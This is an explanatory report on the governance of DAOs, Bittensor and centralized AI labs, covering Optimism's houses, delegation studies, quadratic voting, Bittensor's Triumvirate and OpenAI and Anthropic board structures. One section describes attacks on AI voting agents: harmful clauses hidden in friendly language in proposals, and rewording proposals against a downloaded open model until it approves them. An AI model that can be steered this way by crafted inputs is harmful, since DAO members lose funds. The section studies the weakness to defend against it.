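Arbitrum kept token-weighted voting and added a council that can act without a vote. Other projects have tried to repair the vote itself. *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Ali Yahya, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in June 2026 that ten years of DAOs had shown that "direct democracy is a bad idea", but that he expected founders to find better forms. Another investor, Jake Brukhman, replied that governance had turned out to happen almost everywhere except on the blockchain. Yahya's view implies that crude voting rules caused the failures at Compound and Steem and that better rules should prevent them, while Brukhman's implies that founders and companies will keep power whatever the rules.

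### Optimism's two houses

Optimism, like Arbitrum, is a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Other blockchains use its software and pay it a share of their revenue. A company called OP Labs develops the software, and the Optimism Foundation organizes governance.

Optimism divided its voters into two houses. In the Token House, each OP token carries one vote. In the Citizens' House, each member had one vote, so no one could take it over by buying tokens. Optimism's *Governance in Season 8* (2025) describes the most elaborate version of the system, which had three kinds of citizen. Up to 1,000 users could join if they had used the network enough and could prove that they were real, distinct people. At least 100 apps qualified based on how heavily people used them, and at least 15 blockchains based on how much revenue they contributed. Optimism had earlier tried to judge users by their values,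 but switched to measurable activity.

Optimism's citizens had equal votes only within their own group. Optimism (2025) published a joint ballot, later cancelled, that gave half the weight to token holders' delegates and a sixth to each group of citizens (blockchains, applications and users). If 15 blockchains and 1,000 users had registered, one blockchain's vote would have counted about 67 times as much as one user's.

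Most decisions needed no vote in favour. The core developers proposed software upgrades, and an advisory board of programmers approved them. An upgrade then went ahead unless token holders or one of the three citizen groups vetoed it. A veto needed fewer objections if several groups objected, which gave the groups a reason to cooperate. Only the Token House approved operating budgets.

For a long time, neither house could enforce its decisions. A delegate complained in a petition that they could not execute code and did not even control their own voting contract (getty.gfxlabs.eth, in *Petition*). Optimism partly fixed this in Season 8, when its security council took over the voting contract.

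The system shrank quickly in 2026. In January, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that voters would no longer direct the project's progress but would instead hold OP Labs to account, mainly by vetoing its spending. Optimism also paused a programme that rewarded people for useful work they had already done. In June, on the last day of Season 9, Optimism Foundation's *Governance Update #12* announced that the Citizens' House would stop operating "for the indefinite future". The foundation also planned to ask voters to put it in charge of the treasury.

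The foundation's main reason was that few citizens voted and turnout was falling. It suggested citizens had less need to vote, because businesses using its software could now decline an upgrade or run the system themselves. This is plausible for a company with engineers, but an ordinary user can't run a blockchain alone. One member replied that Optimism was "officially killing the DAO", and another asked what would now stop large token holders from taking control.

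It is hard to say how much of this was the community's failure. The foundation argued that coordinating many separate teams had taken too many resources, and in its *Council Dissolution Proposal* it said that the benefits of an elected grants council did not justify the overhead. GFX Labs, a delegate, replied in a comment on the foundation's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) that the foundation had set the council's goals and kept changing them. In 2024 the council had 12 million OP to give to related blockchains, but the foundation changed who was eligible while people were applying. If GFX Labs is right, the community never really led the grants.

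The Citizens' House is still the best evidence here on whether token voting is at fault. Its members didn't vote by wealth, yet participation was low, and the foundation could suspend the house that was supposed to hold it to account. Giving each member one vote stops anyone from buying a majority on the market, but it doesn't give members time to study proposals or make them independent of the organization that writes the agenda.

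Token holders still have some power. They can remove the foundation's directors, and in late October 2026 the foundation had to ask their permission to refund fees to selected business partners. But it refused to disclose the partners, their number or the terms of each deal, according to 品傳媒's *Optimism擬以ETH退還定序器手續費拉攚夥伴 OP單日大漲約20%* (2026). The foundation would publish only the total, as a range of percentages of its fee revenue. Voters who approve such a plan can't later check whether a particular deal was fair.

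### Paying people to take part

Optimism had also tried to raise participation with money. On 9 February 2023 it gave 11.7 million OP, worth about $28 million, to more than 300,000 accounts. More than half of the OP went to 57,204 accounts that had delegated their votes, an average of about $280 each. The rest rewarded use of the network and other activities. Users knew that a reward was coming, but not when it would come or what they had to do to earn it.

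The political scientists Andrew Hall and Eliza Oak studied the airdrop's effect on about 1.2 million accounts and summarized their results in *Did OP Airdrop 2 Increase Governance Engagement?* People who got large rewards for delegating were probably already more interested in governance, so Hall and Oak compared accounts with similar delegation records whose rewards differed for other reasons, such as how much they had spent on fees. Accounts with larger rewards went on to delegate and vote more, and the effect on delegation was stronger among small holders. New delegations also jumped after the announcement.

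Their summary does not give the size of these effects, and they leave open whether the money was well spent. Some people may have delegated only to qualify for the next reward. In a16z crypto's *The web3 governance lab*, Hall and Oak say incentives work "at least temporarily". That article discloses that Hall advised the research team at Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in Optimism. Tokens are also an unreliable reward. By the end of October 2026, the same 11.7 million OP would have been worth about $1.4 million.

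A later study gives some idea of how quickly such effects fade, though it measured use of the network rather than voting. In Optimism's *Did OP Airdrop 5 Increase User Retention Rates?*, Hall and others compared users just above and just below the threshold for a reward. A gift of 50 OP raised the share of users still active by 4.2 percentage points after 30 days and by 2.8 points after 60 days, so a third of the effect had gone in a month.

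Delegation costs less than payment, but it helps only if delegates vote. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, Hall and Sho Miyazaki examined 18 DAOs from 2021 to 2023, with over 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. Holders had delegated only about 17% of voting power, and the average delegate voted on 33% of proposals. Accounts that had voted more often were more likely to delegate. Participation rose substantially in DAOs that built a website to help holders find a delegate, even relative to other DAOs over the same period.

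Other research on delegation is less encouraging. In *The Impact of Delegation Mechanism on Governance Participation*, Liu, Lu and Lu used Lido as a comparison to study MakerDAO before and after it introduced delegation, and found that delegation reduced users' participation. Because the study compared only two DAOs, something else that happened at MakerDAO could explain the result. Campbell, Casella and colleagues (2022) avoided that problem in *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* by running controlled experiments, in which some participants could delegate to better-informed people and others could only vote or abstain. Participants delegated too often, and groups made worse decisions than when everyone voted or when the uninformed could abstain. When many people follow a few experts, the group loses the information the rest had, and the experts' mistakes count for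 more.

Holders do seem to notice how delegates vote, which makes delegates answerable, though only to investors. Fan, Shu and Xie's *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd* studied MakerDAO and called a vote correct if it supported a proposal that raised the token's price or opposed one that lowered it. When a delegate's share of correct votes was one standard deviation higher, the tokens delegated to them grew 1.5 percentage points faster in the following month.

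### Quadratic voting and extra accounts

Quadratic voting is meant to limit the power of wealth while still letting people express how strongly they feel. Each person has a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on one question costs *n*² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two votes cost 4, and ten cost 100. The tenth vote alone costs 19 credits, so people have a reason to save their extra votes for the questions that matter most to them.

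Suppose Alder gives every member 100 credits to spend over a year. Rosa, who thinks Ines's chemistry model is dangerous, spends all of hers to cast ten votes against it. Nine members who mildly like the model spend one credit each, so Rosa wins by ten votes to nine. With one vote per person, she would have lost by nine to one.

Now suppose Rosa can divide her credits among ten accounts. Each account has 10 credits, enough for three votes at a cost of 9, so she casts 30 votes instead of 10. With a hundred accounts, she casts 100. Splitting a budget equally among *k* accounts multiplies the votes by roughly the square root of *k*.

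The trick works just as well if Alder hands out credits in proportion to tokens. A holder of one million tokens would have 1,000 votes, while a thousand people with 1,000 tokens each would have about 31,600 between them. But the large holder could match them exactly by splitting the tokens evenly among a thousand accounts. Opening accounts costs almost nothing, so the result could be worse than ordinary token voting, because large holders who honestly use a single account would lose most of their power while dishonest ones kept all of it.

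Quadratic voting therefore depends on proof of personhood, a check that each voter is one real person with one account. Optimism accepted two kinds for its citizens: Passport, which combines evidence from a person's other accounts, and World ID, which relies on an iris scan. These checks reduce privacy and exclude people who refuse them. They also don't prevent bribery. An attacker can still pay a hundred real people for their votes, and quadratic pricing makes each person's first few votes the cheapest.

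A little evidence suggests that counting people instead of tokens helps. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) found that power became more concentrated over time in three DAOs that voted by tokens, including Compound, and less concentrated in Proof of Humanity, where each verified person had one vote. But Proof of Humanity is a single organization, and neither it nor Optimism shows how well identity checks work when an attacker could make millions by passing them.

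### DAOstack's careful design

DAOstack, which sold software for running DAOs, raised $30 million in 66 seconds in 2018. Its designers recognized that few members can read every proposal. Members voted with reputation that the DAO gave them, while others could stake DAOstack's token on whether a proposal would pass. Proposals that attracted enough stake could pass with a majority of the votes cast, while the rest needed a majority of all reputation. Stakers profited if they were right, which was supposed to encourage them to find the proposals worth the members' time.

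*The rise and fall of DAOstack* (Davó et al., 2025) covers all 92 DAOs that used the software and draws on interviews with six core users. The voting system worked, but the financial incentives behind it did not. Most of the DAOs were small and short-lived. At one conference, 2,700 people joined a DAO to choose the best presentations, and more than 30 new DAOs followed, but people soon abandoned most of them. The DAO meant to govern DAOstack itself broke up in early 2020 after its members and the company disagreed about its aims. The developers stopped supporting the software in early 2021, and the last important user, dxDAO, voted to leave in April 2023.

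High transaction fees were a major reason DAOstack failed, while Snapshot offered free voting. Most new companies fail, so DAOstack's closure is not strong evidence against its voting rules. It does show that good rules can't sustain an organization if members find voting expensive and confusing, or have little reason to return. The open software gave some protection, because dxDAO was able to put up its own version of the website after DAOstack switched off the original, and carried on for several months.

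### AI agents as voters

Buterin has proposed to deal with the shortage of attention by giving each member a personal agent, a language model trained on their writing and stated values. The agent would vote on routine matters and refer important or unclear ones to its owner, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*. Buterin prefers this to delegation, which he thinks leaves people powerless once they have handed over their votes. Other agents would summarize public debates, and cryptography would keep members' data private.

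He distinguished this from a system in which "AI becomes the government", which he called dystopian because it would produce poor decisions while AI is weak and could be catastrophic once AI is strong. People can overrule their personal agents, but this distinction matters less if they stop checking on them, as most token holders already have with their delegates. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* dates the proposal to February 2026. It promotes a rival scheme and objects that the agent would interpret people's values when they could express them directly.

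In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Arbitrum. The AI read each proposal, the forum discussion and the record of similar decisions, then chose the option it judged best for the organization's long-term growth. Its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter.

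Most of these votes were easy to predict, since the winning option had on average 94% of the voting power. In the 156 contested cases, the AI matched the result only 54.2% of the time. Its choices did not look especially wise either, since on yes-or-no proposals the token's price rose after about half of the decisions it supported, a similar share to the decisions voters actually made. Capponi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might do better.

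The test measured agreement with the majority, so even a better score would not show that an agent can represent a person. A member who often disagrees with the majority needs an agent that does so too. In the contested cases, the AI agreed on average with 67% of voters, but those voters held only 45% of the voting power, which suggests that such agents might benefit small holders.

If most members' agents run on the same few models, many votes that look independent could share one weakness. Suppose 10,000 Alder members use agents that each have a 5% chance of misreading a malicious proposal. If the errors are independent, about 500 agents vote the wrong way and the proposal probably fails. If the agents all run on one model and make the same errors, there is a 5% chance that all 10,000 vote the wrong way. The company that supplies the model could also change the agents' votes with an update,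 which would give it the kind of power that exchanges had over their customers' tokens on Steem.

Rizvi (*The Cognitive Penalty*, 2026) argues for this reason that DAOs should run small open models on their own machines. Rizvi took ten real Optimism proposals and added a clause, in friendly language, that let the foundation take tokens from people who had not voted for six months. The model Qwen-3.5-9B rejected the altered proposals in all 200 trials when it answered immediately. When it reasoned at length first, it rejected them in 68.5% of trials, and in most of the others it reached no verdict. So a single setting, such as whether the model reasons before answering, can make all the agents that run on it fail together.

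Open models also have a drawback that Rizvi's test did not measure. An attacker can download the same model and reword a proposal until it passes, then submit it to the real vote. Members could defend themselves by using different models, but Ethereum's long effort to stop one version of its software from dominating suggests they would need encouragement to do so.

### Repairs that nobody has tried at scale

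Payments for participation and websites for choosing delegates have the best evidence, because researchers compared similar accounts or DAOs with and without them. Both increase the number of votes, but neither has been shown to improve decisions, and a DAO that pays for votes may get careless ones.

Personal voting agents are still at the design stage. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 academic papers and found only isolated work on AI in blockchain governance, with no common account of its security risks. Several ideas in Hall's *What the History of Democracy Can Teach Us About Blockchain Governance* are also still at the design stage. Hall would hold elections for delegates on fixed dates, so that voters need to pay attention only occasionally. The delegates would appoint expert managers and could dismiss them at any time. Optimism has also moved towards fewer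 votes and more expert management, but its managers came from the foundation and the company that were already in charge.

Applying any of these repairs to AI would be a further step. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that people have explored letting communities govern how AI models should behave but have not put it into practice. Some AI networks have DAOs or are considering them, but the survey found that votes at two such projects, Modulus Labs and Giza, would cover technical settings, not the models themselves.

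## Bittensor: who controls a decentralized AI network

In July 2026 Bittensor paid about $414,000 a day in its token, TAO, to the people whose computers do its AI work, according to Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026). But TAO holders have no vote on the network's rules. Three keys belonging to one foundation control its software, and in April 2026 the team behind Bittensor's best-known model left, saying that one man controlled the keys.

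### How the network pays for AI work

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a market for one service, such as answering prompts, translating text or storing files. A subnet's owner defines the task and how to grade it. Miners do the task, and validators test the miners and score the results. Separate machines order the transactions on Bittensor's blockchain. Anyone can stake TAO with a validator, which gives that validator's scores more weight and earns the staker part of the validator's income.

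The network pays all of them with newly created tokens, called emissions. Each new token slightly dilutes the existing ones, so all TAO holders help pay for the work whether or not they use it. As with Bitcoin, there will never be more than 21 million tokens, and the flow of new ones halves from time to time. Weiss (2025), in *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer, just halved*, reports a halving in December 2025.

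*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) reports that the network then gave 41% of a subnet's emissions to miners, 41% to validators and their stakers, and 18% to the subnet's owner. According to Bittensor's *Releases*, owners have been able to change the split once a week since October 2026 but must leave at least 33% for miners.

The software caps each miner's scores, then adds them up in proportion to stake. The cap is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded, and any score above it is lowered to that level. Suppose three validators score two miners, Kofi and Lena.

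| Tokens staked with the validator | Score for Kofi | Score for Lena |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Only 45 of the 100 tokens support a score of 0.9 for Kofi, so the software lowers it to 0.5. It also lowers Lena's 0.6 to 0.5. Kofi then gets 60% of the miners' pay instead of the 66% the original scores would have given, so the rule has limited how much the largest validator could help a favourite.

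Now suppose the largest validator has 51 tokens and the others have 27 and 22. Its score of 0.9 for Kofi stands because more than half of the stake supports it. The highest score for Lena with that much support is 0.1, so the software cuts the other two validators' scores for her to 0.1. Kofi gets 87% of the pay. This is the same rule that restrained a validator with 45% of the stake, but it helps a validator with 51% overrule the others.

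Validators also earn more when their scores are close to the consensus. This discourages them from favouring their friends, but it penalizes the first validator to notice that a popular miner's work is bad.

Investors decide how much each subnet has to share out. Until February 2025 the 64 largest validators divided the emissions among subnets. Bittensor then gave each subnet its own token, called alpha, which people buy with TAO. *Understanding Bittensor's Taoflow Upgrade and Its Impact on Emission Distribution* (Miller, 2026) reports that from November 2025 a subnet's emissions depended on whether it attracted and kept staked TAO. In July 2026 the formula changed again, and emissions began to follow the average price of the subnet's token. Another upgrade that month sharply reduced payments to subnets with low prices. According to Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026), the upgrade would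 raise the share of the top eight subnets from 32.8% to 52.7% and cut the share of the bottom 94 from 38.4% to 12.5%.

### Who held the stake

Lui and Sun analysed 6.66 million daily snapshots, each of one account on one subnet, from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025. The snapshots covered 121,567 accounts on all 64 subnets then active. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, so they may have an interest in finding fault with a competitor. But the blockchain data are public, so others can repeat the calculations.

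On the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts together held a majority of the stake. Concentration was lower on larger and older subnets. These percentages somewhat overstate the concentration, because most accounts belonged to miners, who do not need a large stake to do their work. Among validators alone, the top 1% still held 66% of the stake on the median subnet.

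Lui and Sun also tested whether the network rewarded good work. They used correlations, which are 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. The correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95 for validators and 0.50 to 0.80 for miners. The correlation between a miner's reward and its "trust" score was only 0.10 to 0.30. Lui and Sun conclude that rewards depend mainly on stake and only weakly on quality.

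The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for concentration. The formula is designed to pay validators more if they have more stake. The formula for a miner's pay does not include the miner's own stake, so the correlation between the two may arise because successful miners keep their earnings staked. The trust score measures how much validators agree about a miner, and they could all agree on a poor judgment.

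As a remedy, Lui and Sun propose capping each account's counted stake at the 88th percentile. On the median subnet, a coalition would then need about 20% of accounts to reach a majority, up from 1–2%. But a rich holder could avoid the cap by splitting tokens among many accounts, as is possible in quadratic voting without identity checks.

The study's data stop the day before subnets got their own tokens, so its figures may not describe the present network, but large holders are still central to it. In July 2026, people had staked 48.7% of all TAO with the validators of the root network, which spans all the subnets. *Root Reborn* concedes that these stakers had favoured validators that were already large, and promises that new rules will help newcomers compete.

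### The theft of July 2024

On 22 May 2024 somebody used leaked credentials to publish a false version of Bittensor's software on PyPI, a public library of programs, and nobody noticed for almost six weeks. Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* explains that the attacker had changed a single file so that the program sent users' private keys to a web address much like that of the Opentensor Foundation, which ran the project.

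The attacker began emptying wallets at 7:06 pm UTC on 2 July. The foundation spotted the unusual transfers at 7:26, and by 7:41 it had stopped all transactions by putting the machines that run the blockchain behind a firewall, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bittensor wallets drained* puts the loss at about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million.

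The foundation stopped the chain in 35 minutes without a vote, about as fast as the small groups of key holders that Elem and Talmon studied acted. According to Bittensor's release notes, the software gives a highly privileged user a similar power to put the entire chain into a "safe mode."

The foundation later announced a plan for several organizations to share in running these machines, according to The TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*. That would make it harder for one organization to shut down the network, but it would also mean that several had to agree to a halt like the one in July 2024.

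### Covenant's exit

Covenant AI ran three subnets on Bittensor and used the network to produce Covenant-72B, a large language model that more than 70 contributors trained over the internet. On 9 April 2026 its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre" and said that its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, still controlled the network. Steeves had stepped down as the foundation's chief executive two months earlier, according to The TAO Daily.

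Steeves answered most of the accusations the next day. The table lists the accusations, his replies as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), and what blockchain records could settle.

| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply | What the records could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He had no such power, but he sold some of the subnets' tokens, which lowered emissions as anyone's sale would | Whether anyone used a privileged command, and how much the sales reduced emissions |
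| He took away Covenant's power to moderate its channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the power | Nothing, because the channels were on the chat service Discord |
| He declared Covenant's infrastructure obsolete | He was not sure what this meant | Very little, because the accusation concerns a public statement |
| He sold tokens to put pressure on Covenant | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | The size and timing of the sales, but not the motive |
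| He controls the three-person group that approves upgrades | He did not reply | Who signed each upgrade and when, but not who influenced the signers |

Both men may be partly right about emissions. A subnet's income then depended on the TAO flowing into and out of it, so a large investor could reduce that income by selling. Steeves said he had no privilege that other holders lacked, but few of them could have sold enough to have much effect on a subnet's income. He also said he sold because the subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all of their miners' pay, which the records could confirm.

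When Steeves said he could not suspend emissions, he was referring only to his personal powers. The three key holders could change the emission rules, so whether he could have suspended emissions through them depends on whether he controlled them. That was the only accusation he did not address.

The evidence on that point comes mainly from Tao Papers, a website that appeared on the same day as Dare's announcement. According to Unchained, the site claimed that 38 of the 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 had started from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two signers had approved them within minutes. Anyone can check the order and timing of the signatures on the blockchain. The signers could have studied the code beforehand, so quick approval does not prove that they were obedient. But if the claim is right, outsiders had almost no time to object between the first signature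 and the last.

Dare also had token sales to explain. Within hours of the announcement, Covenant's wallets sold subnet tokens for about 37,200 TAO, worth roughly $10 million, in two main transactions of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, according to The TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, which estimates that subnet tokens lost more than $300 million in value altogether. TAO fell from $338 to $285 in two hours. Steeves called the departure a "deep betrayal", while Dare blamed the fall on Steeves's own sales, according to Index.vn (2026).

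Someone who had really lost faith in the network would also sell, so Covenant's sales do not show that the accusations were false. But the right to leave was unequal. Dare kept the team, the research and the models, and got millions of dollars for the tokens. Investors who learned of the decision from the announcement could sell only in a falling market, and the miners were left with subnets that had lost their developers.

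One of Steeves's defenders, the owner of another subnet, said that Steeves had built the first versions of two of Covenant's subnets, found developers for Dare and handed over one subnet's owner key without charge. If so, Dare had less reason to complain about the sales, but the help also supports Dare's wider point that much on Bittensor depended on one person's favour.

### Replacing an owner who leaves

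Steeves responded to the exit by promising that investors would be able to replace a subnet's owner. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) describes the first version, which took effect in July 2026. People lock up a subnet's tokens in support of an account, and their support, called conviction, grows the longer the tokens stay locked. Once a subnet was a year old and total conviction exceeded 10% of its tokens, ownership passed to the account with the most conviction. In August, another upgrade required a single account to reach 18%.

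At the rate set in July, conviction reaches 63% of the locked amount after about 43 days and keeps approaching the full amount. A challenger who locked 20% of a subnet's tokens would therefore need about 99 days to reach conviction equal to 18% of the subnet's tokens, which gives the owner and other investors more than three months to respond. The current owner's locked tokens count immediately.

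The new rule would have helped the investors Covenant left behind if enough of them had acted together. It also lets a rich outsider buy control of a successful subnet, including the owner's share of its emissions. Miners and customers get no say under the rule unless they buy tokens.

### Ocean Protocol and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

A similar quarrel had split another group of AI networks six months earlier. In 2024 Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance and agreed to merge their tokens into one, which kept Fetch.ai's ticker, FET. Ocean's foundation withdrew in October 2025. Humayun Sheikh, Fetch.ai's chief executive, then accused Ocean of converting about 661 million Ocean tokens meant for its community into 286 million FET and selling much of the FET. Ocean denied any wrongdoing.

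As on Steem, the dispute was about a promise. The blockchains record the conversion and where the tokens went next, but they don't show what Ocean had agreed to do with them. Whichever side was right, ordinary holders had little protection. Ocean's foundation could leave the alliance by announcing it, while someone who had already exchanged OCEAN for FET could return only by buying OCEAN at the market price.

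### Three keys

Bittensor's own documentation supports Dare's claim about formal control, so the claim does not depend on leaked documents. According to the page *Governance*, as of mid-2026 every privileged change goes through a master permission called sudo, which is held by a multisig of three Opentensor Foundation keys known as the Triumvirate. The network once had a "senate" of leading validators, but the developers removed its voting system from the software, and no on-chain vote has replaced it. Another page of the documentation calls this arrangement a "centralized model" that was useful for getting the network started.

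The foundation plans to replace it, but the launch has slipped. On 11 June 2026, Taostats' *Governance* (2026) noted that the code was unfinished and had not reached even a development network. Eight days later, a preview of the official documentation, Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), described the new system as live from 24 June. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated on 3 August, warns that the system is not yet in use on the main network, so the preview was probably written for a launch that did not happen.

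The three keys almost certainly still controlled privileged changes at the beginning of December 2026. An upgrade in late August could take effect only after the Triumvirate signed it, according to RaoFoundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)*. As of 11 November, Bittensor's list of releases included upgrades from September and October and several planned ones, but no launch of the new governance system, which Steeves had promised before the end of the year.

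In the meantime, the foundation has made upgrades easier to check. It publishes the code of each one, and anyone can rebuild the program and compare it byte for byte with what the key holders are about to approve. This check would expose a substitution like the one at Tornado Cash, but it doesn't let anyone other than the key holders refuse an upgrade that does what its authors intend.

Central control has also let the developers work quickly. They released eleven upgrades in July and August 2026. When one of the August upgrades made it cheaper to take over a subnet, the developers raised the cost in the next one, within the month. But several of these upgrades also set the rules for who could own a subnet and how the network divided hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, and people with a great deal of money at stake had no vote on any of them.

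### What the planned system would change

Under the plan, only a group of up to 20 appointed proposers could submit a change. In an earlier version, the foundation controlled most of the proposers' accounts, according to The TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input as Bittensor Redesigns On-Chain*. The three members of the Triumvirate would have seven days to vote on a proposal. It would go forward if two approved it, and fail if two rejected it or the week ran out.

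The proposal would then go to as many as 32 reviewers. Sixteen seats would belong to the root validators with the most stake, and sixteen to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices, chosen again every 60 days. The reviewers could cancel the proposal if at least 51% of them (17 of 32) voted against it. If they did nothing, it would take effect.

| For | Against | Not voting | Result |
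|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 | 0 | Takes effect immediately, because 75% are in favour |
| 0 | 0 | 32 | Takes effect after 24 hours |
| 0 | 16 | 16 | Takes effect within two days |
| 15 | 17 | 0 | Cancelled |

So two people could make a change final if no reviewer voted, or even if sixteen reviewers opposed it and none supported it. Some people may hold both kinds of seat, which would lower the number of reviewers needed to cancel a change. If eight people did, there would be 24 reviewers, and 13 could cancel it.

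This would still be a real improvement on control by three keys, because people outside the Triumvirate could for the first time stop something it wanted. The plan also sensibly guards against anyone suddenly buying influence. A validator would need about 30 days of recorded stake to qualify for a seat, which rules out using a flash loan, and a subnet would have to be at least 180 days old.

The weakness is that reviewers would have to notice a bad proposal, understand it and gather 17 votes to cancel it, all within two days. They would be fewer and richer than the citizens who could veto upgrades at Optimism, and would have more reason to pay attention. But anyone who could keep 16 of them from voting to cancel a proposal could prevent its cancellation.

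The reviewers also could not replace members of the Triumvirate. Appointing or removing a member would be a privileged change, so one of the appointed proposers would have to submit it and two of the three members would have to approve it. If the members wanted to stay, all 32 reviewers acting together could only keep cancelling the changes the Triumvirate sent them.

### Whether anyone checks the models

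Neither the present system nor the planned one includes a step for checking whether an AI model is safe. The Triumvirate and the reviewers deal with changes to the blockchain, such as changes to how it pays people and who can own a subnet. A subnet's owner decides what its miners should build and how its validators should grade their work.

A subnet's owner could make safety part of the grade by having validators test whether a model refuses to help make a poison, so that miners earn more for models that pass. But nothing obliges an owner to do so, and a subnet that rewarded only helpful answers to chemistry questions would pay miners less for every refusal. Bittensor also aims to make subnets cheaper to open. Opening one cost about 1,300 TAO before the July upgrade, which Bittensor expected to lower the price towards an ordinary transaction fee.

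The new governance system may let proposers vote to switch off emissions, which are a subnet's income, for subnets that clearly abuse the system, according to The TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. Abuse may mean only collecting payments without doing useful work, but the same vote could penalize a subnet that produced a dangerous model.

In July 2024 the foundation could protect users' tokens by halting Bittensor's blockchain, because the tokens existed only there. Miners run a model on their own computers, so they could keep using it even if Bittensor stopped paying them or the chain halted.

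Bittensor's method of dividing emissions could even help a dangerous subnet grow. If a harmful service attracted investors, the price of its subnet's token would rise, and the subnet would receive more emissions. Under the planned system, the subnet's owner might also become a reviewer, because sixteen of the seats would go to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices.

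## How centralized AI labs are held to account

Bittensor's three key holders can change the network's rules without asking anyone else. At the largest AI companies, a few people have even more control over the models, but they depend on employees and investors, and courts and governments can find them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both run into these limits since 2023.

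### The board that lost

In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Its members chose their own successors, and their duty was to OpenAI's mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had no seat on the board. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

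When OpenAI's board removed Altman, nobody had the votes to overrule it. But more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and investors also pressed for his return. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman was back after four days and that most of the directors who had removed him then left.

OpenAI's board had the formal power, but the employees could leave and take the knowledge that made the company valuable. Bitcoin's users had used similar leverage in 2017, when they defeated the miners who controlled most of the mining power by making it clear that they would not go along with them. OpenAI's employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at an $86 billion valuation. ChatGPT's users had no part in the outcome.

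An independent review later found that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. The employees therefore did not overrule a safety decision, but they would have had the same means and financial incentive to resist if the board had dismissed him to stop a dangerous model.

Employees can also leave for good. Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI before starting the company in 2021. They took their expertise but not OpenAI's models, so they had to raise money and train new ones. By contrast, Hive's founders copied the whole of Steem in less than three weeks.

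### Who can replace whom

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation now owns 26% of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all its directors. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI also agreed that the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety standards. This agreement is firmer than an ordinary company policy because an outside official is a party to it.

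Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, though the chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, does not. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for directors in both roles "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Ordinarily, a group of employees assesses each new model. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe enough to release, unless the safety committee steps in.

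Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026) explains in more detail in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Who holds the shares | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Four of the seven directors |
| The seven founders, jointly (one share) | The other three directors and most shareholder questions, with 50.1% of the votes |
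| Public shareholders | The remaining 49.9%, which matters only if the founders cannot agree |
| Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law gives them a vote |
| Employees | A few specified matters |

Nobody could buy enough shares to do to Anthropic what the Golden Boys did at Compound. Someone who bought every share on the market would still have a minority of the general votes and no say over the trust's four seats. Public shareholders can't remove anybody, and according to the filing, their votes will generally make no difference. Such arrangements are common, though rarely this strict. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

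Anthropic's trust is supposed to restrain both the company's founders and its investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust's five trustees should have no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

The trust's majority on Anthropic's board is fragile. In April 2026 the company announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority, as quoted on a forum by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. By October one of their seats was empty, leaving them with three of the six serving directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

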